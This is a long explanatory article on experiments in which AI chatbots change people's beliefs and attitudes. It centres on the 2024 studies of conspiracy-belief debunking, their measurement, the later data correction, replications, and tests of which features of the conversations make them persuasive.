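# How conversations with AI change beliefs and attitudes: conspiracy belief, punitive attitudes and how long the effects last

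## What it means for a chatbot to change a belief, and how it is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write from very large amounts of text. Since 2024, psychologists and political scientists have been testing whether chatbots can persuade people. A volunteer spends perhaps ten minutes discussing a government policy, a moral question or a conspiracy theory, which explains an important event as a secret plot by powerful people. The researchers compare the volunteer's views before and after the conversation. The views usually change, and some of the change remains weeks later. The direction of the change depends on the chatbot's instructions. In a *debunking dialogue*, the researchers tell the chatbot to argue against a false belief that the participant holds. In a *promoting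 dialogue*, they tell it to argue for a conspiracy theory.

### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

"Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone" is a factual belief, which is true or false and can be tested against evidence. "Burglars get off too lightly" is an attitude, an evaluation of something as good or bad, deserved or undeserved. Specifically, it is a *punitive attitude*, a preference for harsher punishment. This differs from how wrong the person thinks burglary is, since someone can find an act appalling and still want short sentences for it. Signing a petition for longer sentences is a behaviour.

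When a chatbot lowers someone's confidence in a false claim, their beliefs become more accurate, which people of any politics can call an improvement. A change in attitude, such as coming to prefer shorter prison sentences, doesn't in itself make someone more accurate. Whether it is good depends on values, or on how the change came about, such as whether the AI's claims were true and whether the person knew it was trying to persuade them. Real cases often involve both kinds of change, since a sincere view about prisons can rest on a mistaken belief about crime rates.

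Studies need to measure behaviour separately from attitudes, because behaviour does not reliably follow them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. In the second experiment, telling the AI to concentrate on information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but had the weakest effect on signing of the eight versions.

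Those correlations are weak evidence on their own. With eight versions, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and all eight had such similar effects on signatures (between 16 and 24 points) that there was little variation for attitudes to predict. In a more informative exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

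### The standard experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used the now standard design for studying conspiracy beliefs. Participants describe in their own words a conspiracy theory they find credible and the evidence or experience that led them to it. A language model condenses this into one statement, the *focal belief*, which the participant rates on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Software then randomly assigns each participant to either a debunking dialogue, in which the AI answers their stated reasons, or a *control conversation* with the same AI on an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or whether cats make better companions than dogs. Afterward, all participants rate their focal belief again.

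Researchers who want to know whether a change lasts contact the same people days or weeks later for a third rating. Many also ask about beliefs or attitudes that the conversation did not address, and a change in these is called *spillover*.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation. Dropouts can undo this balance. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of people left the debunking dialogue without giving a second rating, against 2.4% in the control group. If the people who left were those the AI annoyed most, the average overstates the AI's effect. Costello and colleagues therefore reran the analysis assuming that no dropout's belief had changed, and the effect was still 12.5 points.

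The rated statement raises two further concerns. It often includes the participant's own evidence, so people might lower their rating only because they concede that one detail was wrong. Writing out their reasons might also weaken or strengthen their belief before they first rate it. Costello and colleagues tested both possibilities. Belief fell by 10.9 points under the standard procedure, by 13.3 when the statement left out the personal evidence, and by 10.3 when people rated their belief before elaborating. The sample was too small to detect small differences between these versions, but neither problem can explain most of the fall.

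The design is also quite selective. Of the 3,988 people who began the first experiment, 1,828 described nothing that counted as a conspiracy belief, and the final analysis included 1,290. The results therefore apply to believers who are willing to write a coherent paragraph about their belief at a computer for pay.

The same method measures attitudes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader or have a neutral chat, and then rate their agreement again. The proposals came from a fixed list of ten, so participants could start anywhere on the scale.

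### An invented example

Suppose a debunking dialogue takes the treated group from an average of 80 to 64, while the control group goes from 80 to 78. A month later the treated group stands at 70 and the control group at 77, so a difference of 7 points remains. Assume also that ratings have a standard deviation of 20. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average.)

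| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | 80 − 64 | 16 points |
| Effect net of control | 16 − 2 | 14 points |
| Relative change | 14 ÷ 80 | 17.5% |
| Cohen's d | 14 ÷ 20 | 0.7 |
| Persistence at one month | 7 ÷ 14 | 50% |

The second row is the most reliable measure. A *percentage point* is one step on the 0–100 scale, and it is easy to confuse with a percentage of the starting value, which the third row shows. On this kind of scale, relative change also depends on how the statement is worded. If participants had rated the opposite statement, "Oswald acted alone", the treatment group might have gone from 20 to 36 and the control group from 20 to 22. The net effect would still be 14 points, but the relative change would be a 70% increase.

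*Cohen's d* divides the difference by the standard deviation, so that researchers can compare effects measured on different scales. The result depends on which standard deviation they use. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the dialogue and 24.6 afterwards. The first figure was smaller because only people who rated their belief at 50 or more could take part. Dividing the 10.9-point fall in belief by the average of the two standard deviations gives the published d of 0.54. Dividing the same fall by the first alone would have given 0.70.

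*Persistence* is the share of the immediate effect that remains when researchers ask participants again. Both the immediate and the later effect must be measured relative to a control group. Persistence does not measure the size of an effect, since a 2-point effect that lasts in full has a persistence of 100%.

The invented figures are close to real ones. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in the debunking group and by 1.4 points in the control group, a net effect of about 13 points (d = 0.88). The effect varied a good deal between people. Among those who started above 50, 23% of the debunking group ended below 50, on the "false" side of the scale, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

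### Why belief falls in the control group

The control group in the example dropped 2 points even though nobody tried to persuade it, probably because of *regression to the mean*. A rating reflects both a person's settled conviction and how they happen to feel at that moment. If researchers admit only people with high ratings, some of those people will have given a higher rating than they usually would, and their second rating will tend to be lower.

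The size of the drop follows from a short formula. If *m* is the average rating in the whole population, *x* the average of the selected group, and *r* the correlation between two ratings by the same people when nothing has influenced them, then

expected second rating = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*).

With *m* = 40, *x* = 80 and *r* = 0.95, this gives 40 + 0.95 × 40 = 78, the control group's final score. With a less steady measure, say *r* = 0.75, the group's score would fall to 70 even if nothing had influenced it, and in a study without a control group, that ten-point drop would be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

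Conspiracy beliefs are stable compared with other survey answers. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, a study from New Zealand, cites earlier work in which seven monthly surveys gave an intraclass correlation of 0.91, meaning that lasting differences between people made up about nine-tenths of the variation in answers. Regression to the mean should therefore be small, which fits the control group's fall of 1.4 points in *Just the Facts*. Boredom, or second thoughts from writing the belief down, may also have contributed to that fall. None of this changes the estimated effect, because the treated group went through the same things and subtracting the control group's change removes them.

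### What researchers expected before 2024

A net fall of 13 or 14 points after one short conversation would have surprised most people in the field, because the usual account explained conspiracy belief by people's motives. In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) grouped these motives as epistemic (wanting to understand one's surroundings), existential (wanting to feel safe and in control) and social (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). If a belief meets needs like these, counterevidence seems unlikely to change it. A believer can also treat any official denial as part of the cover-up.

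Even if a conspiracy belief serves a psychological need, it might still give way to a good enough rebuttal. Douglas and colleagues also noted that research had not shown that conspiracy beliefs satisfy the needs that draw people to them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because their evidence was too weak and too generic.

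Those earlier corrections had a poor record. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most of the interventions did not work. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a later analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, pooled 56 samples with 27,996 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.16, where g is Cohen's d with a small adjustment for sample size. At a standard deviation of 20, that is about 3 points. Stasielowicz rated 82% of the studies as at high risk of bias. According to Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, nearly all of the studies measured belief only immediately after the intervention, and a few interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking. Chatbot experiments contribute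 little to this average, as Stasielowicz knew of only a handful.

The averages of 0.16 and 0.88 come from different kinds of study, so they don't show that chatbots are five times as effective. Stasielowicz found larger effects where the arguments addressed the beliefs that the questionnaire measured, and slightly larger ones where people believed more to begin with. The chatbot design has both features. Its entry rule also narrows the standard deviation used to calculate the effect size, which makes the effect size larger. Some of the gap is real, but we can't tell how much from the two averages.

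Part of the pessimism about corrections also came from how one meta-analysis averaged its results. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin concluded from that meta-analysis that attempts to debunk false claims about science "were, on average, not successful" (d = 0.11). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced the null result to the averaging of two different quantities. One was how far a correction lowered belief, counted as positive. The other was how much of the misinformation's influence remained afterwards, counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost (+5) with the five not lost (−5) gives zero, as if the diet had no effect.

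Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the pooling by arguing that debunking a claim means eliminating belief in it, not just weakening it. They put the effect of correction alone at d = 0.39 and suggest that even this may be too high, because ineffective corrections seem to be missing from the published record. People therefore do revise such beliefs, but usually only partly.

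An older meta-analysis, *Debunking*, found much larger effects, with d between 1.14 and 1.33, in experiments on misinformation that researchers had presented to people. Debunking worked less well when people had thought of reasons to support the false claim. The chatbot design asks people to give such reasons before the AI's first message, so on this evidence it should have made debunking harder.

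### Deep canvassing

The best earlier evidence that one conversation could change people's attitudes for months came from *deep canvassing*, in which a campaigner knocks on a stranger's door, asks for their view on a contested issue, listens without judging and trades personal stories about it. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this with 56 canvassers and 501 voters in South Florida in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). The deep canvassing conversations took about ten minutes, while the comparison group had a conversation about recycling. Three months later, the voters who had been deep canvassed were still more accepting of transgender people than the comparison group.

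Later trials found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments with 6,869 voters. Conversations that used only arguments had no measurable effect on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. When the conversations also included exchanging stories, attitudes changed for at least four months. The effect size (d) was 0.08, which is less than 2 points if the standard deviation is 20. Two experiments on attitudes to transgender people found effect sizes of 0.08 and 0.04.

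Listening may matter less than canvassers suppose. In *Listen for a change?*, trained canvassers held video conversations with 1,485 people, and the researchers varied the story and the listening independently. The story reduced prejudice, and the reduction lasted at least five weeks. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), activists applied the method to the issues of prisons and policing. Support for jailing fewer people was higher after a week, but the effect held up poorly against a counter-message and at six months.

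Plain argument failed in the immigration experiment, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot relying mainly on facts will fail to change belief in a conspiracy theory. Like the rest of the canvassing work, that experiment was about changing attitudes, and a person can accept every figure about immigration and still dislike immigrants. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so facts can contradict it.

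## The 2024 conspiracy-belief experiments and their correction

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Costello and colleagues published in *Science* in September 2024, is the best-known test of whether facts from a chatbot can weaken a conspiracy belief. In two experiments, Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by roughly 20%. Only the first experiment had follow-ups, and in that one the belief had not recovered two months later.

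The article's data contained errors. *Science* warned readers in June 2026, and the team released corrected data that September. The corrected data include fewer participants, but belief still fell by roughly 20%. The overall sample sizes below are the corrected ones. The effects in points and the other detailed results come from the manuscript that *Science* accepted in 2024, so they may differ slightly from the corrected results.

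### Eight minutes with the chatbot

The team chose a chatbot because a prepared rebuttal can easily miss the point that matters to a particular reader. Committed believers often know far more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence.

The first experiment ran in January 2024 on a panel of paid survey-takers, with quotas to match the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories from a standard questionnaire and did an unrelated task. They then named and rated a focal belief using the standard procedure, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the one-sentence summary. The researchers meant to exclude anyone who rated the summary below 50 or said it misrepresented their view.

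For the debunking dialogue, the researchers gave the model each person's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief and to use simple language. They used the participant's written explanation as the opening message, so the AI's first reply addressed that person's evidence. Three rounds followed, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The AI's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with lists and headings. The model had no web access and relied on what it had learned in training. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI.

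*Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian version of an article Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote for *MIT Technology Review*, describes one such argument about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Believers often point out that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel, and conclude that the hijacked planes cannot have brought down the World Trade Center. The chatbot agrees that jet fuel does not melt steel but disputes the conclusion. It cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, which says that burning jet fuel gets hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half, and adds that this is enough to bring down such towers.

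Four in ten participants had a control conversation instead, on one of three topics. All three gave similar results, so the researchers pooled them.

A second experiment ran in two waves in February and March 2024. In the first experiment, 72% of people had named a conspiracy theory they believed, more than earlier surveys of Americans had suggested. Reading a list of 15 theories beforehand might have influenced their answers, so the researchers dropped the list and softened the question, noting only that "some people call these" conspiracy theories. This time 65% named one. The researchers also disabled pasting to stop participants from using a chatbot to write their answers.

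After the correction, 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second passed the screening. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their focal belief both before and after the conversation, and the main analyses use their answers. All the participants had signed up to take surveys. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people who take part in conspiracy groups or events, or people outside the United States.

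### How far belief fell

In both experiments, belief fell much more after a debunking dialogue than after a control conversation. A 95% confidence interval, shown in the second row, is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Result in the 2024 manuscript | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall net of the control group | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
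| Cohen's d | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Relative fall, debunking group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Relative fall, control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The well-known 20% figure is the fall in belief in the debunking group alone. Subtracting the control group's fall leaves about 20% in the first experiment and 16% in the second. The values of d are high partly because the cut-off at 50 narrows the spread of ratings. Dividing the fall in points by d gives a standard deviation of about 15. If the standard deviation were 25, which is plausible when people use the whole scale, the same falls would give d values of 0.67 and 0.49.

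In the first experiment, about one believer in four stopped believing because of the conversation, at least by their own rating. After it, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below 50, against 2.4% of the control group. Most of the others still believed, often with less confidence, so the average fall of 17 points includes both people who stopped believing and people who only became less sure. An outside expert commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024) noted that someone who goes from 95% to 85% sure is still a believer.

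The AI wrote the sentence that people rated, and its wording might exaggerate the change. Later experiments tested this directly, but the first experiment allows a partial check. For 303 participants, the chosen theory closely resembled one of the 15 on the questionnaire, which were worded in advance. Ratings of those questionnaire statements fell by 12.0 points relative to the control group (7.5 to 16.6). This is smaller than the 16.8-point fall for the AI-written sentences, but still large, and the two intervals overlap.

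Belief also fell in a smaller supplementary study on Lucid, a survey marketplace whose respondents tend to be less attentive, by 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1). Careless answering, if it had any influence, probably made the effect look smaller, since someone who barely reads the AI's messages has little reason to change their rating.

### The most committed believers

The conversations also reduced belief among the people most committed to their conspiracy theory, though by less than average. Participants rated how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, from 0 to 8. Among those who chose 8, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, less than half the average effect in either experiment. The confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect in this group could be close to zero or close to the average for all participants. This is the weakest of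 the article's main claims, but it matters most for the view that conspiracy beliefs come from identity or psychological need, which implies that the most committed believers should be immune to argument.

Other signs of commitment made less difference. Participants' initial confidence explained only an additional 0.2% of the variation in the result. Among participants in the top tenth for general conspiracy thinking, who endorsed nearly all 15 theories on the questionnaire, belief still fell by a net 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4).

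The subject of the theory also made little difference. The researchers sorted the theories into 12 common types, and belief fell significantly in 11 of them. Belief in fraud at the 2020 US presidential election fell by 10.6 points and belief in theories about Covid-19 by 11.8, although both subjects divide Americans by party. A test found no statistically significant differences between the types, but with so many small groups it would miss moderate ones.

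Trust had a clearer influence. The conversations worked better on people who trusted generative AI and on those who trusted institutions. Among people with almost no trust in AI, belief still fell by an estimated 6.7 to 13.6 points, according to a statistical model that looks for differences between subgroups. But these people had agreed to the study and stayed to talk to a chatbot, so the estimate may not apply to those who distrust AI so much that they would leave. Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

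### Ten days and two months later

The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. At ten days 631 people answered, and at two months 529 did. Both times, average belief had moved by less than one point since the end of the conversation. At two months the confidence interval for this change was about −2.2 to 2.3 points. Close to 100% of the effect therefore persisted. The second experiment had no follow-ups, so the article's evidence for a lasting effect comes from 529 people.

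By two months, 32% of the debunking group and 31% of the control group had dropped out. The similar rates are reassuring, as is the fact that those who left the debunking group had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. But people whose doubts had faded may still have been less willing to return. The researchers tested this by assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original rating, and the net fall was still 12.7 points. However, they assumed that only 14% were missing, which is close to the dropout at ten days but less than half the dropout at two months. A rough calculation using the two-month dropout gives a similar average fall of 11.4 points, if the 68% who stayed in the debunking group kept the full 16.8-point fall and the rest lost all of it.

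A drop in belief that lasts two months is hard to explain as politeness. Participants might lower their rating just after a conversation because they can tell what the researchers hope for, but they would have to remember to do so again in a short survey weeks later. Some, however, could have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it to be consistent.

These effects came from a single conversation, so the experiments can't show whether a second would lower belief further or whether people would tire of the argument. It's also unknown what participants read or heard about their theory during the two months.

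### Other theories and intended behaviour

The researchers used the questionnaire of 15 theories to look for spillover. They removed any item that matched the participant's focal belief and compared ratings of the rest. Average belief in these other theories fell by 3.1 points after a debunking dialogue and rose by 1.6 after a control conversation, a net difference of 4.7 points (d = 0.21). Most people rejected many of the theories from the start, so their ratings had little room to fall.

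The effect was larger for theories that participants had rated above 50 beforehand. Belief in those fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group, a difference of 6.1 points. The control group's fall looks like regression to the mean, because this analysis includes only theories that participants had initially rated highly. Two months later the groups still differed by 5.3 points, so most of the spillover had lasted.

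People who learn that one favourite theory has an ordinary explanation may well question the others. The spillover could also be partly an artefact. The researchers used GPT-4 to decide which questionnaire items matched a person's focal belief, and any match it missed would count as an unrelated theory. Participants might also have rated every theory lower immediately after the conversation because they could see that the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories. The difference at two months counts against this last explanation.

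In the second experiment, participants said they were more inclined after a debunking dialogue to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Both effects were about 0.4 on a standardised scale. The question about other believers combined ignoring them and arguing with them, which are rather different responses. Hardly anyone had wanted to join a protest in support of the theory to begin with, and willingness to do so fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

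These are intentions, and the one attempt to measure an action failed. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to write a petition against each participant's theory, then asked the participant to sign it, but many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For example, one participant thought that the government was hiding aliens, and the petition called for more government openness about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. When other people later judged 404 of the petitions, a majority of raters saw real opposition to the theory in only 49% of them. The researchers discarded the measure, so the experiments offer no evidence on whether people who say they believe less also act differently.

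### Whether the AI told the truth

If the AI had persuaded people with invented facts, the experiments would be weak evidence that facts change minds. Costello and colleagues therefore hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims the AI made in sample conversations covering 11 groups of conspiracy theories. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political slant.

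The sample was small compared with thousands of conversations. If a random sample of 128 claims contains no false ones, the true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 2.3% (a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit at three divided by the sample size). The uncertainty is greater here because claims from the same conversation aren't independent. Even so, the AI clearly did not depend on frequent false claims to persuade people.

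The evidence is less clear on whether the method lowers belief only in false theories. About 1.2% of participants, roughly 25 people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments on people. The AI had the same instruction to talk them out of it. Belief in these true theories did not fall, and the difference from the false ones was statistically significant. However, the estimated 6.5-point rise has a confidence interval from −39 to 52, so the true effect could be a large fall or a large rise.

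### What went wrong with the data

In February 2026 the article won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. About three months later, the researchers told the journal about problems with their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In June *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible fault while the editors investigate.

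Phelan, writing for the journal *Science* in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that someone told the researchers their public dataset did not reproduce some of the article's exact values. The researchers found that their analysis code had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the published dataset. They sent the journal a corrected analysis that started from the raw data, and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

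Some of the screening problems are visible in the accepted manuscript. For the first experiment, Costello and colleagues report that 1,190 people began the survey and list six groups they removed. Subtracting all six leaves 753 people, but the analysis includes 774. For the second experiment, they give a sample of 1,553, but the numbers of men, women and others add up to only 1,407. That is 90.6% of 1,553, the same as the share of participants who said the AI had summarised their belief accurately. The larger total therefore seems to include people the researchers said they had excluded.

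The corrected data appeared on 29 September 2026 in the research archive Dryad, as a new version of *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024).

| | 2024 manuscript | September 2026 record |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, after screening | 774 | 748 |
| Second experiment, after screening | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Total given in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Fall in belief given in the abstract | about 20% | about 20% |

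The new abstract also keeps the claims about persistence, deeply held beliefs, spillover and intentions. The manuscript described robust standard errors, which allow for uneven scatter in the data, but the original code calculated ordinary ones, and the correction uses ordinary ones too. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the averages. The correction uses intentions to protest only from the second wave of the second experiment, because the question in the first wave did not make clear whether the protest was for or against the theory. A fuller package in another archive, Zenodo, contains the code and an itemised list of changes.

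Even if the people removed had inflated each experiment's result by two points, most of the effect would remain. If the correction only removed 26 people from the first experiment, they would have needed an average net fall of about 74 points to raise the result from 14.8 to 16.8, which is hardly credible. The second experiment lost up to 207 people, who would have needed an average net fall of 25 points to inflate its result by the same amount. That is possible, but it would mean that the people wrongly included responded about two and a half times as strongly as the rest.

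Thomas Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said journals should rerun an article's analysis from the researchers' own data and code before accepting it. That check would probably have exposed the mismatched counts two years earlier in this case.

### Checks by other researchers

Rerunning a corrected analysis can show that the arithmetic is right, but not that the effect would appear again with new people. Several sets of results bear on whether it would.

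The weakest evidence comes from the public. The team's website, debunkbot.com, let anyone argue with the chatbot and drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first months. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) used data from Costello to study the visitors who finished the conversation and agreed to share their answers. Afterward, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% had not moved, and 17% were more certain.

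Dollman's analysis does not re-examine the experiments' data, although Dollman calls it a replication in the subtitle. The website had no control group, so nobody can say how many visitors would have changed their rating anyway. The 17% who became more certain are therefore not evidence that debunking backfires. The visitors were also unusual for conspiracy believers. Some 68% leaned towards the Democratic party, more had a doctorate than had only finished high school, and a number said they believed that birds are not real. About 6% rated their theory at 0 both before and after, so their ratings could not have fallen. Another 3% gave 50 both times, perhaps because the slider started there and they did not move it.

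Dollman's own conversations with the chatbot are more useful. In a conversation about the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, the chatbot wrote long, rather general replies and became evasive when pressed for details. It gave its most convincing evidence only when Dollman asked for the single most damaging fact. Dollman then tried the claim that a low-carbohydrate diet has benefits beyond cutting calories, and rated it 55% likely. The chatbot argued as if Dollman were confident of something absurd. Dollman suggests that a better design would aim for the level of confidence that the evidence supports, instead of always trying to lower confidence. The experiments did not need such a design as long as nearly all the theories were false.

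Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the article's results in two independent experiments. This is stronger evidence than any check of the original spreadsheet, because the merging error could not have affected new data from new participants. But Retraction Watch reports no sample sizes, effect sizes or follow-ups, so it is unclear how closely the results agreed or whether the change lasted.

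Two more recent studies used the same basic design. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, published in August 2026, replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and belief fell again. This partly addresses a limitation Costello and colleagues had raised, that their result might depend on one company's model. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues collected new data and found net falls of about 11 and 13 points. These are close to the 12.3 points of the second 2024 experiment and well below the 16.8 of the first, so about 12 points is a better guide to the effect of one conversation than 16.8.

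## Experiments on why the conversations work

Several features of a debunking dialogue might change someone's mind. The participant reads a lot of evidence from an AI that the instructions describe as neutral, and the AI answers objections over three rounds. The participant then rates a sentence that an AI wrote. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues report two experiments that try to separate the effects of these features, with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Other teams have tested some of the same features in different ways.

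### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that the content of the arguments changes people's minds. Believers may hold on to a theory partly because nobody has given them a good answer to their particular reasons, and a language model has enough information about most subjects to supply one. If so, the effect should mostly disappear when the AI is not allowed to use evidence. It should remain when the format changes or when people think they are talking to someone else, and a sufficiently well-informed human should be equally persuasive.

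Another possible explanation is that people trust the AI as a source. They may assume that it is politically neutral and accept what it writes without weighing it. If so, the effect should shrink when participants learn that the AI is meant to change their minds, think a human is writing, or think the AI is biased towards their political opponents. The effect should also be small among people who distrust AI.

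The format could also matter. A chatbot doesn't lose patience, and it can weaken a person's objections one by one over several rounds. If so, a *static message*, a single persuasive text with no exchange, should change beliefs much less, and a debate might make people defensive.

The fall did not shrink much when researchers changed the rating procedure, and there was little or no fall after unrelated conversations. Both results are evidence against the remaining possibility, that the fall is partly an artefact of measurement.

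Content, trust and format could all contribute, so the experiments have to show how much of the effect depends on each.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In the first experiment, 1,290 believers each talked with GPT-4 in one of eight randomly assigned versions of the procedure. One version was the standard debunking dialogue, and each of the others changed one feature of it.

If an experiment randomly assigns people to versions of a conversation that differ in one feature, and belief falls less in one version, that feature or chance must be responsible. Comparing successful conversations with unsuccessful ones could not establish the cause. A successful conversation might contain more evidence simply because the theory was easier to refute.

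| Version | What changed | Fall in belief, points (95% interval) | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | – | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | – |
| No facts | The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Inform only | The AI's task is to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short replies | The AI must be as brief as it can | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
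| Disclosed aim | Instructions say the AI will try to persuade | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Debate | Instructions announce a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| General statement | The rated sentence omits the person's evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Early rating | People rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |

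The last column adjusts for starting belief, and a minus sign means that belief fell less than in the standard dialogue.

Only the no-facts version did clearly worse. This experiment had no control conversation, so all the falls probably include a drift of about 1.4 points, as in the second experiment's control group. Subtracting that drift leaves falls of 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 with them, so the effect without facts was about a quarter as large. Among people who started above 50, 5.7% ended below 50 in the no-facts version, compared with 16.5% in the standard dialogue.

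Each of the other six comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the effect, so any one of these changes could have reduced the effect by a quarter and gone undetected. Together, the six give a more precise estimate. On average, belief fell by 0.6 points more in these versions than in the standard dialogue (−2.1 to 3.3), so a typical change of this kind probably reduces the effect by no more than a fifth.

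Another limitation of this method is that it shows the effect of removing each feature only while the others stay in place. If evidence and a patient manner were each enough to change beliefs, removing either one would make no difference, and both would wrongly appear to have no effect. Costello and colleagues did not remove features in combination, so they can't rule this out for the features that seemed not to matter.

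Two of the versions also changed less than their names suggest. In both the disclosed-aim and the debate version, participants still read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", and the AI worked from the same prompt as in the standard dialogue. People in the disclosed-aim version therefore read that the AI would try to change their minds and then that it was neutral. People in the debate version argued with an AI that was as polite as in the standard dialogue. The results suggest that announcing an aim or a contest does little to weaken the effect, but neither version tested how people would respond to an AI that seemed partisan or hostile.

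### What the AI wrote when it could not use evidence

The no-facts prompt told the model to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but to persuade without "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or other appeals to reason. The model mostly complied. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, such as that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag on the Moon, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It asked participants to think about other people, such as the victims and first responders of 11 September, in 91% of its opening messages. It cited a credible source in 2% of them, compared with 80% in the standard dialogue.

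Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the opening messages for 16 persuasive strategies, which they grouped into five families. One family, rapport, includes finding common ground and attending to the feelings behind a belief. The no-facts messages scored as high on rapport as the standard ones but persuaded far less. The inform-only and short-reply messages scored more than a standard deviation lower on rapport than the standard ones but reduced belief at least as much. This is good evidence that rapport is not the main reason the conversations work, because it differed widely between versions and the drop in belief did not follow the same pattern.

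The amount the AI writes doesn't seem to explain the effect either. In the short-reply conversations, the AI wrote 588 words instead of 1,226 and made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. But a large study on British political issues found that dense information was especially persuasive. Eighteen claims is still a lot for a short chat, so the short replies may not have cut the evidence enough to weaken the effect.

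The no-facts prompt removed factual claims, citations and logical argument all at once, so the loss of any one of them could be the main reason for the result. It also led the model to add other material, mainly stories and appeals to empathy. Someone who offers detailed evidence about the World Trade Center and gets a reminder about grieving families in reply might reasonably feel patronised, which could explain some of the lost effect.

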